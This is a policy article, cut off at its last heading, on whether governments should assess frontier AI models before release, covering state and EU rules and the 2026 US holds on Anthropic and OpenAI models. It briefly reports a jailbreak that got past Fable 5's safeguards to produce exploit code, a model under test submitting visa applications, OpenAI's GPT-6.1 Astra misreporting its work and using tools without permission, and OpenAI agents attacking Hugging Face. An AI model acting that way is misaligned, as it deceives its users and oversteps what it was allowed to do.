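# Should Governments Assess Powerful AI Before Release? The Case, the Objections and the Problem of Public Trust

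## What it means to assess an AI model before release

Pre-release assessment of artificial intelligence is the examination of an AI model's risks, by a government or on its behalf, before the developer makes the model available outside the company. It ranges from tests that a government laboratory runs at the developer's invitation to a law that bars any model from reaching customers until an authority consents. Most software has never faced such an assessment. Companies release programs when they like, and lawsuits, fines and investigations deal with any harm later, an approach called after-the-fact regulation. New drugs, airliners and nuclear reactors, by contrast, need permission first. Since 2023, people have disputed whether the most capable AI models should be treated like ordinary software or like reactors. The dispute is hard to settle partly because many people who want a government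 check doubt the government that would carry it out.

### Frontier models and the path to release

The dispute concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), excludes narrow systems, such as a program that only designs molecules, arguing that more targeted rules suit them better even though they may also be dangerous. Its definition also requires that a model could have capabilities sufficient to threaten public safety severely, for example by enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon. The paper deliberately says "could" because developers cannot reliably predict which dangerous abilities a new model will have, so a rule that applied only to models of proven danger would apply too late. The paper concedes that its definition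 is too imprecise for a statute.

Legislators have based their thresholds on the computing power used to train a model, because they can measure it. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which is a hundred trillion trillion. The European Union's heaviest duties begin at a tenth of that, according to the Washington think tank CSIS in *Toward a Federal Framework*. But computing power is only a stand-in for danger. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, warned when he vetoed an earlier bill in 2024 that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The EU's AI Office can address this by designating a smaller model individually.

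A language model is first trained to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. Further training turns it into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks by itself. Training produces a file of weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The developer's own engineers can start using the model internally at once, to write code or run experiments. The developer may then offer a limited preview to selected customers, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Mythos, a model that found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. General release follows, either as a hosted service, with the weights staying on the company's machines, or as a file that anyone can download.

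"Release" includes limited previews as well as public launches. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, draws a similar line. Under AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless it does so mainly for evaluation. A check at release does not cover internal use, even though thieves can steal unreleased weights and a model can evade its developer's control inside the developer's own systems. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk therefore also covers the development, storage and use of a model.

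How a developer releases a model determines what anyone can do about a mistake. The operator of a hosted model can add a filter, cut off an abusive customer or withdraw the model altogether. If people can download the weights, the developer can do none of this to their copies. It does not know where the copies are and cannot disable them, and a user with modest skill can retrain one to remove its safeguards. A court may order the company to take down the download page, but existing copies will keep working. Regulators acting after release can still punish someone, but they cannot recall those copies.

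### A scale of control

Government interventions before release vary widely in how strict they are. Who bears the burden of proof and what happens if the reviewer does not act are better guides to strictness than whether an arrangement is called "review", "testing" or "oversight". A reviewer may fail to act because of indecision, a backlog or a lack of staff.

| Arrangement | What the developer must do | Who bears the burden of proof | If the reviewer does nothing |
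|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety plan | Publish its method for handling severe risks, and follow it | The state, which must show that the company broke its plan or misled the public | Release goes ahead |
| Notifying a regulator | Give the authority specified information by a deadline | The state, which needs some other legal ground to intervene | Release goes ahead |
| Voluntary testing | Nothing, though it may offer the model for tests | The tester, who must persuade the company that a problem is real | Release goes ahead |
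| Compulsory testing without a veto | Hand the model over for tests | The tester, who must find the danger and then persuade the company, the public or a court | Release goes ahead after the testing period |
| Power to block within a time limit | Submit the model and wait a fixed number of days | The authority, which must justify a block before time runs out | Release goes ahead when the period ends |
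| Approval regime, or licensing | Submit evidence and wait for consent | The developer, who must show that the model is safe enough | The model stays unreleased |

An authority can refuse a release under either a power to block or an approval regime, but the two differ when the authority is overloaded. Under a power to block, a model can be released once the review deadline passes, even if nobody has properly examined it. The danger is a false clearance, in which a harmful model gets through. Under an approval regime, no model can be released without sign-off, so the danger is a false block, in which a safe and useful model is delayed. Cutting the reviewer's staff therefore makes a power to block more permissive and an approval regime more restrictive.

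Small differences in drafting can move a rule a long way along this scale. Suppose a law requires testing and forbids release until the tests are complete, but gives the agency no veto. If the law sets no deadline, it is in effect an approval regime, because the agency can hold a model back by never finishing the tests. The scale also leaves out de facto approval, where no law requires the government's consent but companies wait for it because the government can hurt them by other means, such as export controls. The United States moved towards this in 2026.

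### How licensing entered the debate

Licensing, the strictest arrangement, was among the first that American politicians discussed. In May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee that a new agency license AI development above a certain level of capability. The agency could revoke the licence of a company that failed to meet safety standards. The white paper by Anderljung and colleagues followed in July, with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and think tanks. Its options included a supervisory authority that could identify and punish violations, and licensing for the deployment of frontier models and potentially for their development. The paper warned against both stifling innovation and regulating too slowly to keep up with the technology.

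In September 2023 the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for legislation. Under the framework, an independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models and have the authority to audit them. Congress did not enact the framework.

The states then took up the subject, but the more demanding bills also failed there. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on the operators of large computing clusters. After vetoing it in September 2024, Governor Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the new bill as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. According to CSIS, strongly regulatory bills have likewise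 stalled across the country, while bills close to what leading companies already do have become law. Officials took a renewed interest in checks before release only in the spring of 2026, after Mythos.

### Where current rules stand

As of December 2026, neither US federal law, nor the three state laws on frontier models, nor the EU's AI Act requires developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a general-purpose model.

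California's SB 53 belongs with the published safety plans, though it also requires some notification. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments before or at the moment of release, so the state may learn the results on the same day as everyone else. The company must separately send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its risk assessments for internal use of its models, by default every three months. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that the law relies on companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence because they hold most of the expertise, while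 public bodies gain the means to check their claims. The hope is that the evidence will support better rules later.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The Act lists the company's name, addresses, owners and contact people as the contents of this statement, so the requirement is a registration of the firm rather than a licence based on a judgement of the model. The rest of the Act resembles California's law but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting serious incidents. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further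 rules, so the requirements may become stricter without another vote of the legislature.

The governor of Illinois signed a similar act on 6 July 2026 that also requires independent audits of frontier developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to do so. Registration and whistleblower protections start in January 2027, and the requirements to publish a framework and undergo audits start in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer, and the developer from tying payment to the result. The auditor examines the company's compliance with its framework and the act's other safety duties once a year, so a model could be on the market for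 months before an auditor looked at how the company had assessed it.

The EU's AI Act has applied duties to general-purpose models since August 2025. A developer whose model crosses the 10²⁵ threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer may do the evaluation itself. A voluntary code of practice spells out the details and asks signatories to use outside evaluators unless the model resembles one already known to be safe or no suitable evaluator is available. CSIS note that European rules cover more models than any American state law, and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. But the EU regime is only a little higher than the American ones on the scale of control, at notification plus a duty of self-assessment.

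Government testing in Britain and the United States is voluntary. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, examines models by agreement with their developers and has no power to stop a release. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the centre later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.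 Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure abilities that the model's refusals would otherwise hide.

The centre is now called CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes it as the industry's main contact in government for testing. Other federal arrangements are voluntary too. In August 2026 the White House finalised a framework for testing frontier models, but it had not published the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Six companies have since promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December, although Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Several bills in Congress would go further.

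### Capacity, trust and legitimacy

People arguing about bodies that assess AI models often conflate regulatory capacity, trust, trustworthiness and legitimacy. Regulatory capacity is the staff, money, expertise, access and legal power a regulator has for doing its job. Trust is people's belief that the body will act well, and trustworthiness is whether it does. A body has legitimacy when people accept its right to decide, even if they dislike a given decision.

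An episode from November 2026 shows that an assessor's capacity, its trustworthiness and the public's trust in it can change separately. PBS News, in *AP sources* (2026), carried an Associated Press report that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. The evaluators kept their skills and computers, so the centre's capacity was unchanged, but the request gave outsiders a reason to trust it less. Whether the centre became less trustworthy depends on whether anyone alters a finding to please the White House, which outsiders can hardly observe. A regulator may also keep the public's confidence for years after it has come to serve the firms it oversees, which is known as regulatory capture, because nobody has noticed.

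Legitimacy would matter most if Congress gave the centre the power to block a model's release. A company might then comply with a block it thought was mistaken, much as the losing side in a lawsuit usually accepts the judgment. It would be less likely to comply if it believed that the White House had made the decision and the evaluators had merely signed it.

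## How the US government held back AI models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government kept the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models away from the general public for about two to three weeks, although Congress had passed no law for this purpose. Officials used export controls against Anthropic and made a request to OpenAI. Ten days before the first of these steps, President Donald Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models.

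### From Mythos to an executive order

Anthropic made the first decision itself, and no legal power backed it. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company judged in April that no existing safeguards were good enough for a general release of Mythos, and it let only a handful of organisations use the model. These included partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

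Officials had not decided which part of the government should examine such models. In May CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had to take down an announcement of new testing agreements soon after posting it, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The White House was still working on an executive order at the time. The law firm Pillsbury noted that drafts of the order reportedly gave the government up to 90 days to review a model. Officials argued for weeks over how restrictive and compulsory the programme should be. The version Trump signed on 2 June had a 30-day window and made participation voluntary for developers.

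Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructs federal agencies and puts no duty on AI companies. Most of it concerns the defence of government and private computer systems. Section 3, which deals with frontier models, gave a group of agencies led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a test and a procedure.

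The test is a classified benchmark of a model's cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". A developer can calculate whether it has crossed the computing threshold in California's law, but it cannot do the same with a secret benchmark, so it has to ask whether its model is covered. The test covers only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not bring a model under the order.

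Under the voluntary procedure, a developer can request the NSA's decision, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who receive the model early. Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer plans to give the model to those partners, although news reports usually describe them as a period before public release. The order doesn't limit the time between the partners' preview and a general launch. OpenAI's next model would spend almost two weeks between those two stages.

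The disclaimer limits only how section 3 is read. Nothing in that section may be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials may still use powers that Congress gave them elsewhere, which section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also states that the order gives no one a right enforceable in court, so a company pressured to seek approval could not sue on the basis of the disclaimer.

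The order never mentions CAISI, although it gives a consulting role to the director of NIST, CAISI's parent institute. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the security company HackerOne, told Axios that people would ask whether the centre's role was shrinking or merely changing. Within weeks CAISI was testing the models involved in both disputes.

### The Fable 5 directive

On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations. In the weeks before the release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to the company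 went further and told Reuters that the government had approved the deployment (Freifeld and Shepardson, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not cover.

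The government used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tell a single company privately that it needs a licence to export something. Lutnick cited two provisions. One covers exports to military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Freifeld and Shepardson that the department had never used it before. The stated worry was that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might use the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the first provision fits the letter badly, because Lutnick restricted foreign nationals from every country and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

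A more basic legal doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. American rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil as an export to that person's country. But someone who types a question into Fable receives only an answer, not the model's weights or code. The Bureau stated in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can extract a model's abilities by training another model on huge numbers of its answers, a method known as distillation. The essay counters that engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude that version. It concludes that the directive's legal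 backing was novel and uncertain. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in a federal court in Washington on 23 June.

Accounts differ on what prompted the letter. Both sides agree that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Many found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration.

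A senior administration official gave a very different account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The official said Anthropic brushed off the government's first warnings and its "recklessness" left officials with little choice. Fox Business also reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

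The two sides therefore disagree about the central technical question, whether the jailbreak exposed abilities that attackers could not get elsewhere. Anthropic's comparison is specific enough for other researchers to check, but the company had an interest in the result. The administration's version comes from unnamed sources, and Anthropic said on the day of the letter that it had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If its account is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that the Commerce Department had judged inadequate.

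Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave the fullest official explanation at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). A congresswoman asked him about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the report, but said that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He said that assessing models was CAISI's job. He also confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but an "is informed" letter does not need their formal agreement.

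### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day after the shutdown. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The more dangerous version therefore returned first, to a few organisations, while the public version stayed offline.

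Lutnick published only brief reasons. He wrote that his department had evaluated the risk of the models reaching the wrong hands, and that he had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place. He also credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and a commitment to work with the government on release protocols, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He did not publish a standard that the models had failed on 12 June and later met.

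The controls on both models ended on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the Amazon technique, a narrow jailbreak, in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding work more often. Anthropic said that probably no developer could make a model resistant to all jailbreaks, so the government cannot have required complete protection.

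The company also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for their research. In a letter that Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman saw for Reuters, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

### OpenAI's delay

OpenAI was preparing to launch its GPT-5.6 models while Anthropic's models were offline. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked OpenAI to release the GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On 24 June, Lutnick discussed the model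 with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to a source, Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

This time the government issued no letter and invoked no export rule. OpenAI began a preview of GPT‑5.6 on 26 June with about 20 companies. The government had approved their participation, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), while OpenAI said it had "shared" the list of companies with the government. OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and from the people who defend computer systems. It accepted the delay as the strongest path to a broad release within weeks. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called its situation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

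CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cited a source who said on 7 July that the administration had given the company approval. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. Altman told the broadcaster CNBC that day that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks, but he did not describe them (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*, 2026). Without those details, outsiders cannot judge whether the delay made GPT-5.6 safer.

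### A framework without a public text

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their deadline at the start of August. On 4 August, officials went through it at the White House with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies (Forlini, 2026, *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The administration has not published the text. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework is not. A White House official told reporters that the government did not have to "broadcast" a document just because it was unclassified, The Next Web reported.

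Outsiders know about the framework only through people who were briefed on it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national-security risk. One source said that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch, and officials from several parts of the government will review it. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, where the company's own employees would apparently have limited access. If that is right, the framework also affects internal use, which most rules about release don't cover.

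Models with downloadable weights appear to fall outside the framework. Some observers thought this would help companies trying to catch up, since they would face fewer obstacles. But smaller laboratories did not know whether they could voluntarily submit an open model, and they feared that customers would come to prefer closed products that looked "government-approved". They also worried that a few dominant firms were shaping the rules in private. One source said that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework.

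The framework's apparent omission of open-weight models is also odd from a safety point of view. Nobody can recall weights once they have been downloaded, so a check before release could be most useful for these models. They include the Chinese open models that worry US officials, although a voluntary American scheme would have had little influence over those anyway.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, objected to the secrecy, calling the decision "baffling". On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish the framework. Their request is in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington nonprofit that campaigns for enforceable federal rules.

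### The September accord and the task force

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan centred on internal controls and independent audits, and as a continuation of self-regulation. The document is one page long and includes no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but courts cannot enforce it, and the reported terms do not require companies to obtain consent before releasing a model.

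In October responsibility moved to a new body, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It first acted after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). By the middle of the month the task force had adopted a charter (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force told AI laboratories to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

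The accord originally had no deadlines, but in early December the task force and the six companies agreed on some, which Stan set out. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire its outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. None of these deadlines is tied to a model's launch, so a company could meet them all and still release a new model before its auditor had examined anything.

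### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government when it received the Fable 5 letter. Earlier in the year, it had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, which bars contractors from using Anthropic's AI in their work for the military.

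The courts have disagreed about designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's continuing ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

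These judgments concern whom the government buys from, so they do not settle whether the Commerce Department may restrict a model offered to the public. They do explain why many people suspected in June that officials held a grudge against Anthropic. But officials also held back GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI had recently signed a contract to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems, which weakens the case for a grudge. Anthropic received a legal order and OpenAI only a request, but Fable was already on the market when officials became alarmed, while OpenAI had not yet launched its model and could wait. Security worries could explain both decisions, though they explain less well why Anthropic had only 90 minutes.

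### Was it approval in all but name?

Two think tanks that seldom agree have both concluded that the US government now in effect licenses AI models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one, because the president now determines the standards, the early users and the timing of releases. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) calls the result a "licensing system in disguise". He considers it worse than a formal system, which would at least have to publish reasons and allow appeals.

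The administration rejects the description. "No such permission is required or granted," a White House official told Axios in July, adding that companies alone decide the timing and scope of their releases and that testing is voluntary. The official also said that the June order bars mandatory licensing, but the order only declines to authorise it. Still, the official is right that no rule requires a company to ask before launching a model.

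Other officials, by contrast, came close to describing de facto approval. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. At the July hearing, when a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward, Kessler replied that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of a model, and that companies thinking of skipping the June order's procedure now knew it, according to S&P Global.

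GPT-5.6 is the best evidence that companies do wait. OpenAI wanted an open launch, accepted a restricted one at the government's request and went ahead after officials were satisfied. The Fable letter, then two weeks old, must have made refusing look risky. But OpenAI had been discussing the model with officials since before that letter and already thought it might have to stagger the release, so it might have agreed to a short delay without any threat.

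The Fable 5 episode fits the critics' account less well. Londoño reads it as a warning that companies which avoid the supposedly voluntary tests will face retaliation. But Anthropic had taken part in testing before the launch and, if its side is right, had received the government's blessing. The government acted after release because of a new finding, much as a regulator recalls a product. Anthropic's rivals could learn from this that passing the tests gives no lasting protection. A formal licence normally gives its holder more security, since the authority must follow a procedure to withdraw it.

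The threat also depends on contested law and on developers not knowing their users' nationality. Export controls do not stop a company from serving Americans, but they took Fable off the market because Anthropic could not tell who its users were. A developer that verified nationality could keep serving Americans under a similar order, though it would lose its foreign customers. If the courts decide that answering a prompt is not an export, the bureau would lose much of its power over hosted models. It would probably keep some, because foreign employees who work directly with a model's weights do seem to receive controlled technology, as the *Harvard Law Review* essay accepts.

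"De facto approval" fairly describes the weeks between 12 June and 9 July, when two leading developers could not offer their best models to the public until officials were satisfied. The evidence for the period since then is much thinner. Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release in July, but that does not show that Google waited for an answer. On 1 September Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic had chosen the same division for itself in June, before the government stepped in, so the September release is not evidence either way about whether it needed the government's consent. The June order does not require a developer or an agency to disclose that a review has taken place, so outsiders could not tell whether a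 company had waited for private approval or had never asked for it.

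## The case for government assessment before release

Some critics of how the US government held back models in June 2026 still want a government to examine such models before release. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) calls the government's control over releases opaque and ad hoc. He wants to replace it with compulsory vetting and a ban on releasing any model that fails. The arguments for such a check are separate, and each covers some dangers better than others.

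### Irreversible harm

After-the-fact regulation works when a society can absorb the first few accidents and learn from them. Supporters of assessment fear that the first accident caused by a frontier model could be too large to absorb. If a model helps someone make and release a pathogen, switching the model off won't stop the outbreak. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can switch it off. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that designs an approval regime for AI, opens with a poisonous medicine that killed more than 100 people in 1937 before federal inspectors had collected it all.

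Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons why waiting for evidence of harm is riskier with frontier models than with most products. Dangerous abilities can arise without the developer expecting or noticing them. Developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model that is widely available. A model's abilities can also spread quickly to other people, who may remove the original safeguards. There may therefore be little time to contain a problem after its first signs appear.

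This argument is strongest for downloadable weights and for dangers such as biological weapons, where one successful attack is enough to cause severe harm. It is weaker for a hosted model that criminals use for fraud, because the cases accumulate one by one and the company can study them and tighten its safeguards while the damage is still limited.

### The developer's knowledge and its profits

A developer holds the training records and internal test results, and employs the people who know where the model behaves oddly. Outsiders mostly see what the developer publishes. The developer earns the revenue from a release, while any large-scale harm falls mainly on people who never bought the product. *Certified Safe* treats this split between concentrated rewards and widely spread risks as a market failure that only direct regulation seems likely to correct.

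Developers know the most about their models, which would normally be a reason to leave the decision to them, but they also have a financial reason to read ambiguous results optimistically. *Certified Safe* cites a 2024 *Washington Post* report in which OpenAI employees said the company had pressured its safety team to rush through testing to meet a launch date. An approval regime changes the incentive, because a company must persuade someone else with evidence before it can sell. The reviewer still depends on the company, though, because it needs the developer's records and co-operation to know what to look for.

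### Competition and the careful firm

Suppose two companies are about to launch similar models, and each would like another month of testing. If only one waits, it may lose customers to the other. Neither would wait alone, but both might welcome a rule that made them both wait. Supporters see this as a reason to require assessment by law, even if every executive means well.

OpenAI openly acknowledges competitive pressure in its safety framework, under which it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision. It means that the least careful company could lower the standard for the others. In 2026 OpenAI said it would work with other laboratories on voluntary standards, "with or without government support", and would argue for international standards on when development should slow or stop.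 Voluntary standards help companies that already want to be careful, but they do not bind a company that declines to join, and a national law is difficult to enforce against a developer abroad.

The obvious objection is that companies already restrain themselves. The best example is OpenAI's decision on 28 September 2026 to drop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks without human help, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it had got worse in two respects (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

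Those who trust companies to police themselves can fairly cite this decision in their favor. OpenAI's own researchers found the faults, and the company gave up a product that was weeks from launch, with no reported government order. A federal review might well have missed the problem. The June executive order uses a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to determine which models it covers, and a model can mislead its users about its work without being especially good at hacking.

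The same episode also supports outside assessment. Zeff called it a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI set that bar itself and could lower it. It also ran the tests and judged the result. Outsiders learned of the decision only because it went against release, and they cannot count the models that came close to failing but were released anyway.

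The faults would also have put off customers, because an assistant that misreports its work and uses tools without permission is a bad product. OpenAI's commercial interest therefore roughly matched the public's. The harder test would be a model that customers love but that endangers other people, for instance by giving expert help to any chemist, whatever their intentions. OpenAI could also wait more easily than some rivals because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

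Public pressure may have contributed too. Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened AI companies with action in the Senate unless they slowed down. Little more than a week later, OpenAI announced a general slowdown in its development, TechSpot reported. The announcement also followed an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody can tell how much restraint OpenAI would have shown without the threat and the attack. The episode shows that a developer's tests can find serious faults before launch and that a leading company can survive stopping. Both facts support government review as much as they support leaving companies alone.

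### Bargaining power and secret intelligence

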